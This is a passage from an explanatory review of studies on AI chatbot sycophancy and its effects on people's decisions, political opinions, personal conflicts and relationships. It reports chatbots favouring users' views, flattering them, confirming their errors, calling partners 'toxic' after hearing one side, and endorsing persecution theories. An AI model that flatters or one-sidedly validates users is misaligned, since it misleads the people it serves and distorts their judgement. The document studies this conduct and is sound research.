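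Halfway through, everyone watched a short video about AI that mentioned its sycophantic tendencies. Then 28 people got five general tips on writing clear prompts, and 32 got five tips aimed at sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism. Compared with the general tips, the anti-sycophancy tips cut by about three quarters the odds that GPT-4o would put a wrong item in the same position as the user had. But GPT-4o went on repeating wrong items at about the same rate (p = 0.71), and the final rankings were no more accurate.

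A researcher who had scored only the replies for mirroring would have called the training a success. The mistakes were still there, in a different order. (Because everyone had watched the first video, the study compares two kinds of training and can't show whether either is better than none.)

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

Unlike these two studies, Conlon and Schwardmann's included decisions made without a chatbot, and it was much larger. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each 10 decisions from a pool of 30. Seven of the 30 had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill or revising a probability in light of new evidence. The others depended on people's preferences or on what other participants might do, such as how much of $1,000 to put in a stock fund, or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Most decisions affected what people were paid.

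People read about a decision and said which of two ways they were leaning. Each person made three or four decisions with no chatbot, three or four after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and three or four after talking to a more sycophantic one. The conversations lasted about three minutes and opened with a prewritten message stating the person's leaning. People could edit this message, but only 14% did. Both chatbots had instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one also had a line that began "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning". Half the conversations ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2.

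To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations for and against the options and had another model mark which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the user's leaning. In an average conversation, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's points supported the user's side, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was not unusually sycophantic. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, all of them favoured the user's side, though about two thirds did so less than the ordinary chatbot.

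Two transcripts illustrate the 62% figure. One person was leaning toward taking on a lot of counting jobs at 25 cents each. The ordinary chatbot agreed that this would earn more, but warned that repetitive work becomes tedious and calculated that 20 of them would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5. The person settled on 10. Another person, who was leaning toward fewer jobs, told the more sycophantic chatbot that the work seemed tedious. The chatbot praised the decision, added "Trust that instinct", and gave no reasons to take more, and the person chose four.

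The main outcome is the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. The gap grows if agreement pushes people further the way they already leaned. Without a chatbot, it was 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced it by only 0.03, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two chatbots was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

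The 0.22 is probably a little high. Three of the decisions offered only two options, so anyone who changed their mind had to switch to the other option, and even random changes would bring the groups closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty about these three decisions instead of their choices, the effect fell to about 0.14 but was still significant.

The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions, significantly in 10 of them at a lenient 10% threshold. It grew significantly in only one, the price people would pay for two bags of coffee, and one such result in 30 is no more than we would expect by chance. The researchers found no significant differences between decisions with and without a right answer, or between moral and non-moral ones.

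According to Conlon and Schwardmann, a chatbot that favours someone's view can still lead them away from it because it supplies information. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's points went against the user's leaning, and these are the points the user is most likely to have overlooked. One new objection may influence the user more than two supporting arguments they had already thought of.

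The main alternative explanations fit the data less well. If people were reacting against the flattery, the more sycophantic chatbot should have driven them further from their leanings, but it did the opposite. If the conversation only gave them more time to think, what the chatbot said shouldn't have mattered, but it did. Random noise could also make choices more alike, but it wouldn't have made the answers more accurate.

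### What the experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, recruited through mailing lists in economics, decision research and human-computer interaction. Of these, 84.7% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic. They then predicted how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's choices, and 82.3% said it would widen the gap. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones, and accuracy varied little by field.

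Most of the experts who predicted the direction correctly were wrong about the reason. About one in ten of all the experts thought that more sycophancy would push people further from their leanings. Only six of the 249 predicted both that a sycophantic chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy itself would tend to widen it.

The experts were right about the model's behavior but not the pair's. They seem to have assumed that because the replies leaned toward the user's view, the user would move further in that direction. Anyone who treats a sycophancy score as a measure of harm makes the same assumption.

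The scores were still useful for comparisons. The researchers also scored just the chatbots' first replies to the ready-made opening messages, before any participant could influence the conversation. Across the 30 decisions and both chatbots, the gap narrowed less when these replies were more one-sided, by about 0.07 standard deviations for each extra 10 percentage points of supporting arguments. So a test of the model alone predicted something about the pair, which the benchmark scores in Naveed and Fain's study mostly failed to do. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than ratings of how agreeable or flattering the chatbot was, and flattery predicted them worst. A test that counts the arguments on each side may therefore be more useful than one that measures flattery.

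But because a score of this kind has no natural zero, it can suggest that one chatbot will be worse for people than another without showing whether either is worse than no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had a score well on the sycophantic side of neutral, yet it moved people in the opposite direction from what that score suggested.

### Accuracy and confidence when the chatbot agrees more

Moving away from a first leaning is an improvement only if the leaning was wrong or too strong. Nobody can say whether it was for most of the 30 decisions, so the seven with right answers are the best evidence on whether people's judgement improved. The confidence ratings add information that the choices don't capture.

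| Change compared with no chatbot, in standard deviations | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings | −0.21 to −0.22 | −0.03 to −0.04 (not significant) |
| Size of errors, on decisions with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 to −0.10 (the smaller figure is not significant) |
| Certainty about the final choice, on decisions with a right answer | +0.14 to +0.16 | +0.17 |
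| Certainty about the final choice, on other decisions | +0.12 to +0.13 | +0.19 to +0.20 |
| Gap in confidence between people with opposite leanings | −0.05 to −0.07 (the smaller figure is not significant) | +0.12 |

(The ranges in these results from Conlon and Schwardmann come from analysing the data with and without adjustments for the task and the person.)

After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than without one. With the more sycophantic chatbot, errors were 0.10 standard deviations smaller in a simple comparison, which is significant, but only 0.04 smaller after the adjustments, which is not. The two chatbots did not differ significantly from each other, either without the adjustments (p = 0.54) or with them (p = 0.09). The extra sycophancy may have removed most of the benefit or hardly any of it. It probably didn't leave people much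 worse off than having no chatbot, since the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted estimate extends only to errors about 0.05 standard deviations larger.

These averages combine people whose leaning was right with people whose leaning was wrong, so they can't show how many errors either chatbot confirmed. A chatbot could confirm quite a few errors and still have a better average if it helped enough other people.

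The more sycophantic chatbot had clearer effects on confidence. Both chatbots made people more certain of their final choice. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that the ordinary chatbot was informative, and even that it improved the decisions that had no right answer. Their own data give reason to doubt this, because the more sycophantic chatbot offered more one-sided points, yet it raised certainty significantly more than the ordinary one on decisions without a right answer. The symptom experiment with the scripted voice also showed that certainty is poor evidence of learning.

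People also rated how sure they were that the best choice was above some threshold ($1.50, say) rather than below it. Those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.12 standard deviations further apart on this measure if they had used the more sycophantic chatbot than if they had used no chatbot, but their choices were no further apart. The effect is small, but it is the polarisation that critics of sycophancy had warned of, and an experiment that recorded only decisions would have missed it.

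### Who noticed, and who was affected

In Bo and colleagues' study, 17 of the 24 students (71%) missed the difference in sycophancy between the chatbots. Twelve of them noticed no difference of any kind, and the other five noticed something unrelated to agreement, such as tone or formatting. P5 was among the seven who did describe the sycophancy, but only in the interview afterwards, too late to change how the session went. Other students blamed themselves, such as P13, who thought the work had gone worse with the sycophantic chatbot because of asking it uninformed questions. Bo and colleagues note that fifteen minutes may be too short to learn how a chatbot tends to behave.

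The students also did not rate the chatbots significantly differently on helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment, though they said the corrective one suggested more alternative ideas. With only 24 people, a small difference in ratings would not have shown up. Conlon and Schwardmann, with about 10,000 conversations, found small differences. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this result was only borderline significant.

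This result can be reconciled with Naveed and Fain's finding that participants liked the least sycophantic assistant least. That finding concerns a model that agrees less than usual, and Conlon and Schwardmann's concerns one that agrees more, so people may prefer about as much agreement as today's chatbots provide. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this, and argue that user demand is therefore unlikely to make models more sycophantic. Even if they are right, the present level of sycophancy may be harmful.

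Regular chatbot users seem to have done better in both experiments. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest (p = 0.02). With the more sycophantic chatbot, the two groups had almost identical results. Regular users may be better at getting useful information out of a chatbot than at resisting one that withholds it.

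Bo and colleagues' analysis implies that the sycophantic chatbot lowered lighter users' scores by about 22 points on the 200-point scale for beliefs, and heavy users' scores by only about 4. This is weak evidence, because 15 of the 24 students used chatbots every day, leaving at most nine lighter users. The analysis also did not separately account for the possibility that heavy users would have finished with more accurate beliefs whichever chatbot they had, which could explain some of their apparent protection against sycophancy.

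Worrying about sycophancy didn't seem to help. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people what they saw as the drawbacks of AI, and those who mentioned sycophancy responded to the ordinary chatbot much as everyone else did (p = 0.89). Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a warning banner lowered people's trust in a chatbot but not its influence on them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the more sycophantic chatbot moved people who used AI for personal advice away from their leanings by 0.11 standard deviations, but moved other people, if anything, slightly toward theirs (p = 0.01 for the difference). That difference could be due to chance, since the study compared so many subgroups.

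People might still come to harm if they turned to chatbots for help with the wrong decisions. Before most decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about this decision or a later one. Participants wanted help more often when the decision was complex or had a right answer, and less often when it was a moral decision. They showed no sign of seeking out a chatbot for the decisions where it would push them further in the direction they were leaning.

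### Why the results differ

| | Bo and colleagues | *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 60 | 1,510 |
| Why the chatbot agreed | Orders never to correct the user | Its ordinary behaviour | Its ordinary behaviour, or one extra line of instructions |
| What the researchers compared it with | A chatbot with notes on the user's misconceptions | The same chatbot, after different training for the user | No chatbot |
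| Main result | Almost no improvement, against 49% with the corrective chatbot | Users' errors returned in the advice and the final rankings | Better answers than without a chatbot; weaker evidence of this with more sycophancy |

The results depend a good deal on the comparison group. Bo and colleagues found a gap of about 44 percentage points between novices who used a sycophantic chatbot and those who used a corrective one, but without a no-AI control, we can't tell how much of the gap is harm. If novices working alone for 15 minutes would also have fixed almost nothing, the sycophantic chatbot neither helped nor harmed them, and the whole gap is the benefit of the corrective one. If they would have fixed a quarter of the problem alone, the sycophantic chatbot set them back. Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle leaves the same question open.

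The gap is also larger than what a developer could gain just by making a chatbot less agreeable, because most chatbots don't get notes from a model that has the answers.

A chatbot with orders never to correct anybody is a far stronger treatment than one with a line about helping people feel confident. Even Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot spent nearly a quarter of its points on the other side of the question. The effects differ accordingly. Students' scores with Bo and colleagues' two chatbots were about 0.8 standard deviations apart. Between Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots, the difference in accuracy was at most 0.08. (The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a tenfold difference isn't a matter of units.)

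Some of that tenfold difference may come from sample size. Bo and colleagues chose 24 students because that was enough to detect an effect of 0.6 standard deviations when comparing each student with themselves. Significant effects in studies that small tend to be overestimates, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance. The direction of the effect is believable, since the scores, the quiz and the coded sessions all point the same way, but its size is much less certain.

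These findings are compatible. As in the worked example, a chatbot can leave people better off than having no chatbot but worse off than having one that agreed less. Conlon and Schwardmann's estimates fit this pattern, since accuracy was lowest without a chatbot and highest with the ordinary one, although the difference between the two chatbots could be due to chance. So a developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot can't dismiss the disadvantage of the more agreeable one because users do better with it than with nothing.

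The tasks also differed in ways that probably affect how much harm results. A student debugging a program acts on a theory, and the chatbot writes code based on it, so if the chatbot confirms a mistaken theory, the student can spend the whole session on it. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's decisions involved picking a number after a three-minute chat, and one useful fact could improve the answer even if the rest of the reply was flattering. Few participants probably cared much about their initial view of how to divide a water supply between two growing seasons. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy may have a larger effect when a person's identity or ego is involved.

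## Personal and political judgements, in experiments and in everyday use

A person's identity is more involved in a quarrel with a sister, or an argument about gun control, than in a tax calculation. But quarrels and political arguments rarely have a known right answer. A researcher can record what somebody thought before and after talking to a chatbot, but can't count confirmed errors without knowing which first judgements were wrong. Studies of these judgements therefore measure something else, and each measure depends on a view of what is good for the person.

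| What the study scores | What it treats as harm | When this might not be harm |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The person becomes surer | The person was right and had been dithering |
| Extremity of a political opinion | The opinion moves away from the middle of the scale | The evidence favours a position near one end |
| Willingness to apologise | The person becomes less willing | The other party was at fault |
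| Open-mindedness | The person considers fewer alternatives | The person had already considered them |
| Satisfaction with other people | It falls | The person had been putting up with bad treatment |

Researchers can partly avoid taking sides by looking at what the person considered before deciding. This fits the definition of a deference failure, which includes deferring when one should have checked. For example, if someone stops speaking to a sister after a chatbot approved on hearing one side, and never thought about the sister's version, something went wrong in the pair even if the decision was sound.

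### Conflicts with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues used willingness to apologise as one of their main scores. They first tested 11 models without human participants, using forum posts and advice requests like those in ELEPHANT, as well as 6,560 statements about doing something harmful, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Of the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the harmful action, 47% approved, but most replies did neither. The median model gave a clear verdict on about 1,430 of the 6,560 statements, so it would have openly endorsed roughly one in ten of the total.

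The paper's best-known figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of three percentage-point gaps (48, 51 and 47), one for each set of prompts. The figure can't be a ratio for the forum posts, because the researchers picked posts whose writers the crowd had blamed, so the human rate there is zero.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Two of the experiments used four forum dilemmas where the crowd had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own past. The sycophantic version of this chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. Participants in all three experiments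 then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

| Difference between the sycophantic and disapproving versions, on 7-point scales | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

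The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people knew far more about it than the chatbot did. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI wrote every reply. People trusted the supposed human more and rated the advice more highly, but the label made no detectable difference to how much the reply influenced them. The warning banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had much the same result. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more affected by its approval, and many described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

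Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice.

It is harder to tell how much of the difference the sycophantic chatbot caused. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* (2026), the researchers had instructed the other model to be critical of the user but polite. The 1.04-point gap is therefore between people whose chatbot sided with them and people whose chatbot sided against them. It could come mostly from approval making people more self-righteous or mostly from criticism making them less so. Conlon and Schwardmann raise this objection, and add that the design can't show how either group compares with people who talked to no AI.

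Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. When they tried neutral replies, people often read them as quiet approval, which suggests that a neutral adviser is hard to build. They also say that uncritical approval may leave people worse off than not asking for advice. That may well be true, but their experiment couldn't test it because every participant got advice.

No one knows who was to blame in the real conflicts. For the imagined ones, the crowd's verdict provides a rough standard. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain, in a preprint with the same title, that for the live chats they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so that people's views could shift and nobody would become too distressed. A chatbot that hears one side of an ambiguous quarrel has no good grounds for condemning the user either. Some participants who became less willing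 to apologise may not have been at fault.

The better evidence of harm is that the sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. People usually ask for advice about a quarrel to get an outside view, and these replies failed to provide one regardless of who was at fault.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included a comparison that the conflict experiments lacked. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first of three experiments, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The chatbot had no special instructions for the first group, was instructed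 to validate the person's view for the second, and was instructed to question it for the third. The fourth group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The control conversation, about pets, shows how chatting with an AI affects people's opinions when the topic isn't politics. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with this control, the sycophantic chatbot made opinions 2.68 points more extreme and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. Certainty rose by 4.04 points with the sycophantic chatbot. Without the control, the researchers would have found a gap of about 5 points in extremity between the two chatbots and might have attributed all of it to sycophancy, when nearly half came from the disagreeable chatbot. The gap in the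 conflict experiments may divide in a similar way, but nobody has checked.

GPT-4o with no special instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot also did not push people further in the direction they already leaned. So the evidence that sycophancy makes opinions more extreme comes from chatbots told to agree, and it is weaker for the chatbots people normally use.

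Most sycophantic chatbot replies tell people that their opinion is reasonable and thoughtful, and also supply facts that support it. Rathje and colleagues tested the two separately in their third experiment. Some of the 1,183 participants got a chatbot that validated their view with facts, and others got one that validated it without facts. The disagreeable chatbots came in the same two versions. When the chatbots supplied facts, people's opinions ended up more extreme with the sycophantic one than with the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference when the chatbots did not supply facts. Validation instead determined how much people enjoyed the conversation.

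As in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, one-sided information mattered more than flattery. A developer who removed the compliments but kept the one-sided selection of facts would make the chatbot less enjoyable, and it would still polarise people about as much. User ratings would be a poor guide to polarisation, because enjoyment depends on flattery, which affects people's opinions less.

People were also bad at spotting the selection. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, although both kinds were instructed to take a side. Talking to the sycophantic chatbots also made people rate themselves higher, relative to the average person, on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is a more convincing sign of distorted judgement than more extreme views are, because a five-minute conversation about immigration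 provides little evidence of a person's intelligence.

### Moral dilemmas

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, chose dilemmas in which either choice breaks an obligation, so that no decision could count as correct. In one, a friend has confessed to a crime that an innocent person is suspected of. In another, a friend is about to marry somebody who has been unfaithful. In the third, a person can pay to save a sibling's failing business, but their own romantic relationship would suffer.

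In Korea, 31 people discussed all three dilemmas with GPT-4o, which had different instructions each time. In the "active" version of sycophancy, it praised the person's choice and criticized the alternative. In the "passive" version, it avoided any judgement and told people that the decision was theirs and any choice was valid. In the neutral version, it raised the advantages and disadvantages of both options.

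People changed their choice in only 3.2% of the sessions, so a study that recorded only decisions would have found almost no effect. Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 9.0 points with active sycophancy, 8.4 with passive sycophancy and 4.7 with the neutral version. They also filled in a questionnaire on how open they had been to other views. Their average dogmatism score, where higher means less dogmatic, was 4.09 out of 7 with active sycophancy, 4.29 with passive sycophancy and 5.18 with the neutral version.

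The passive version neither agreed nor flattered, so it would score very well on a benchmark that counts endorsements, and many people would say it respected the user's autonomy. But it left participants about as closed to alternatives as praise did. Some took its silence as approval, as people had with the neutral replies that Cheng and colleagues tried. Most found it insincere and felt it had abandoned its job as an adviser.

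Ryu and colleagues measured open-mindedness, though they call their result a trade-off between confidence and competence. They couldn't have measured competence, because the dilemmas have no right answer. The neutral chatbot had instructions to bring up the other side, so it isn't very surprising that people who used it thought more about the other side. The sample was also small.

A confidence rating doesn't show whether the confidence is well founded here. Participants said after the neutral conversations that answering objections had made their positions more concrete, which seems a good reason to feel surer, while several felt after the active version that there was nothing left to discuss. Some people also don't want more deliberation. One participant, P23, said that when you have already made up your mind, some comforting rationalisation makes the decision feel lighter. If the decision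 was a careful one, the comfort seems harmless.

### Three weeks of conversations

These experiments all measured people right after they talked to a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, from May 2026, reports five studies, including one that lasted three weeks, with 3,075 people. Ibrahim, Hafner and their colleagues studied how repeated agreement affects people's relationships with friends and family, who might otherwise correct a chatbot's bad advice.

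In the first study, 228 people said what they wanted from an adviser. They wanted understanding and reassurance more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted information about equally from both. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for understanding and reassurance, which people in the first study had preferred to get from someone close to them, but no higher for information. In the third study, with 592 people, those who had just used the sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

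For the three-week study, the researchers recruited 1,400 American adults, representative of the census by age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, on topics where agreement might harm them, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

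To create the neutral chatbot's replies, the researchers had GPT-4o write a reply with no instruction to take a side, then used a second request to remove any remaining validating language. This makes the comparison more informative than one with a critical chatbot, because the difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups comes from added approval rather than added criticism.

| After three weeks, compared with the neutral chatbot | Difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
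|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to close friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |

By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. Their satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. People with a narrower gap were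 also less satisfied with their real-world interactions. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but this correlation can't establish which change caused the other.

These effects are small, and only one of the study's four primary outcomes, the preference for AI advice, showed a clear effect. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Rathje and colleagues had found that short conversations inflated people's view of themselves, but the twelve longer conversations in this study did not do so significantly. The two studies used different instructions and comparisons, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

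The three-week study also bears on the question that the conflict experiments left open. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not lead them to blame the other party more, or to take that party's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Both results suggest that a good part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot making people reconsider. (They don't settle it, because the questions were different, and people may have taken the neutral replies as approval.)

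The three-week study had a no-AI control group, but its members filled in only the first and last surveys, and the main results compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. Added approval left people a little less satisfied with their social lives, but this comparison doesn't show whether people who confide in a sycophantic chatbot end up less satisfied than those who don't confide in a chatbot at all.

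It is also debatable whether relying more on a chatbot for advice is bad. It probably leaves someone with wise and patient friends worse off, but may not harm someone whose friends are unkind or give terrible advice. The researchers measured how satisfied people were with others, which is at least the person's own assessment, but they can't tell whether the chatbot distorted that assessment or improved it.

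In a fifth study, after three short, unlabelled conversations, 54.6% of 500 people most wanted to continue with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's results on demand, because the other chatbots in this study agreed with people less than an ordinary chatbot does.

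### People who noticed

Experiments with hidden instructions show little about what people do once they realise that a chatbot agrees too much. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) looked for such people on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. They searched for 73 words related to sycophancy, such as "flattery", and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

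Some users had devised tests similar to researchers'. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, gave it deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others asked the same question with a different slant to see whether the answer changed, tried their prompt on a rival model, or pretended to be somebody else. Asking with the opposite slant is particularly sensible because the user can see how much of the reply depends on their own view.

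Some people who noticed this wrote standing instructions telling the chatbot to challenge faulty reasoning, or learned to ask neutral questions. One gave the example of asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, rather than saying they felt ill after eating one and asking whether bananas cause allergies. The neutral question does leave out a symptom the chatbot may need to know about. Others skipped over the compliments, moved to a different model, or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. If compliments do little to change people's opinions, as the experiment with facts suggests, skipping over them probably gives little protection.

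Discovering the sycophancy could also do harm. One person had become convinced that a project would succeed, largely because ChatGPT had said so. After learning that the chatbot praised everything, the person lost all motivation, gave up the project and no longer knew what to believe. Whether or not the project was any good, the chatbot's praise had left this person without a reliable opinion of it.

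Others said they couldn't trust a chatbot that told them they were right every time they objected. But agreement doesn't always reduce trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) studied conversations about self-driving cars. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the chatbot but hardly changed their attitudes to the cars. When the chatbot was already very friendly, agreement reduced trust because it seemed insincere. People may therefore find it hardest to notice that a chatbot is deferring to them when it agrees fairly drily.

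Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96% of the forum's discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9.46% expressed serious concerns, though these figures are rough because they come from matching words against lists. Some of the people who valued agreement were dealing with trauma or isolation, and reported that validation had helped them recognise that someone was abusing them. In the conflict experiments, becoming surer of being in the right and less willing to make amends was scored as harm, but both changes could help somebody who is leaving an abusive partner.

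Noshin and colleagues conclude that eliminating sycophancy may be a mistake, and they propose adapting the amount to the context. But much of what these users valued may not have been sycophancy. Telling a frightened person that their fear makes sense is warranted if the fear is reasonable, and a forum post rarely contains enough information to judge whether the fear was reasonable.

The posts can't show how common any of this is among users, because they come from people who noticed the behaviour, or had at least read about it, and cared enough to write something. Most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment did not notice it. People like them are missing from the forum, and they are the most likely to keep an error that the AI has confirmed.

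### Real conversations

Chat logs do include people who never noticed anything, and they also show what the model does when nobody has written the prompt as a test. *AI Pandering*, a paper on political conversations, first audits chatbots with invented users and finds that they adopt the user's framing. It then checks whether the same behavior appears in WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

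Two large studies of 2026 used conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read and classify the conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a million conversations from March and April and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. To detect sycophancy, the classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under challenge, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the 38,000, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

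These rates are well below the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on forum posts, but the models, scoring rules and users all differed. Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose writers the crowd considered wrong. Many people who ask Claude about their relationships are presumably in the right, so a chatbot that sided with everyone would do much less damage among them.

Sycophancy was also twice as common when people pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%), and they pushed back most often about relationships. Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples for later models. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. That is a useful improvement in the model, but it doesn't show whether people made better decisions as a result.

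Anthropic says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anybody's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. Some users told Claude they had come to it because they could not find or afford a professional, so their alternative to a somewhat sycophantic adviser may have been no adviser.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with the problem of defining harm, because it judges people by their own values instead of by a standard such as moderation or willingness to apologise. It calls a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking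 the economy above nature when they don't believe that, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't reflect their position.

Under this definition, deferring to an AI is harmful only if it leaves people with false beliefs, values that aren't their own or actions they wouldn't endorse. This avoids the difficulty with the apology score, because a person who refuses to apologise is disempowered only if the refusal is based on a distorted view of the situation or goes against what they care about.

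A transcript seldom shows what a person cares about. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly rated 1.5 million conversations for disempowerment *potential*, meaning features that could lead to disempowerment. The most common severe kind was potential to distort a person's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, the chatbot told people that their theories about being persecuted were "CONFIRMED". In others, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side, or wrote out romantic messages in full and advised how many hours to wait before sending them.

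One in a thousand is rare, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so it would still be a lot of conversations. The figure is not a rate of harm, because it includes people who ignored the reply. It also misses harm that becomes visible only across many conversations, since the researchers examined each one separately.

The logs contain some evidence of what people finally did. Some users sent a message that the AI had drafted, then came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The record for these users is nearly complete, with the request, the reply, the action and their own verdict on it, but only because they returned to tell the chatbot. Looking for regret also misses the most thorough cases, because someone whose judgement has been replaced with a distorted one may never see anything to regret.

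Immediate approval is even less informative. Among conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues note that this may reflect a real wish to defer, not just a weakness of short-term ratings. The share of rated conversations with such potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the mix of people who send ratings may have changed.

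Logs and experiments therefore have complementary strengths. Logs often contain the person's first judgement in their own words and the exact reply, but seldom the final judgement. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they have received guidance, which would show what they decided and, if the interviewers waited a few months, whether they still stood by it. To find out what the chatbot contributed, the researchers would also have to randomly vary how much it agreed, as the three-week study did, and ask the same questions to people who had made similar decisions without a chatbot.

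## How expertise, confidence and stakes change the harm

Most of the results so far are averages over everyone in a study, and an average can hide differences between users whom a chatbot helps and users whom it harms. Researchers call a feature of the user or task a moderator if it changes the size or direction of an effect. The obvious candidates are how much people know, how sure they are, and how serious a mistake would be for them.

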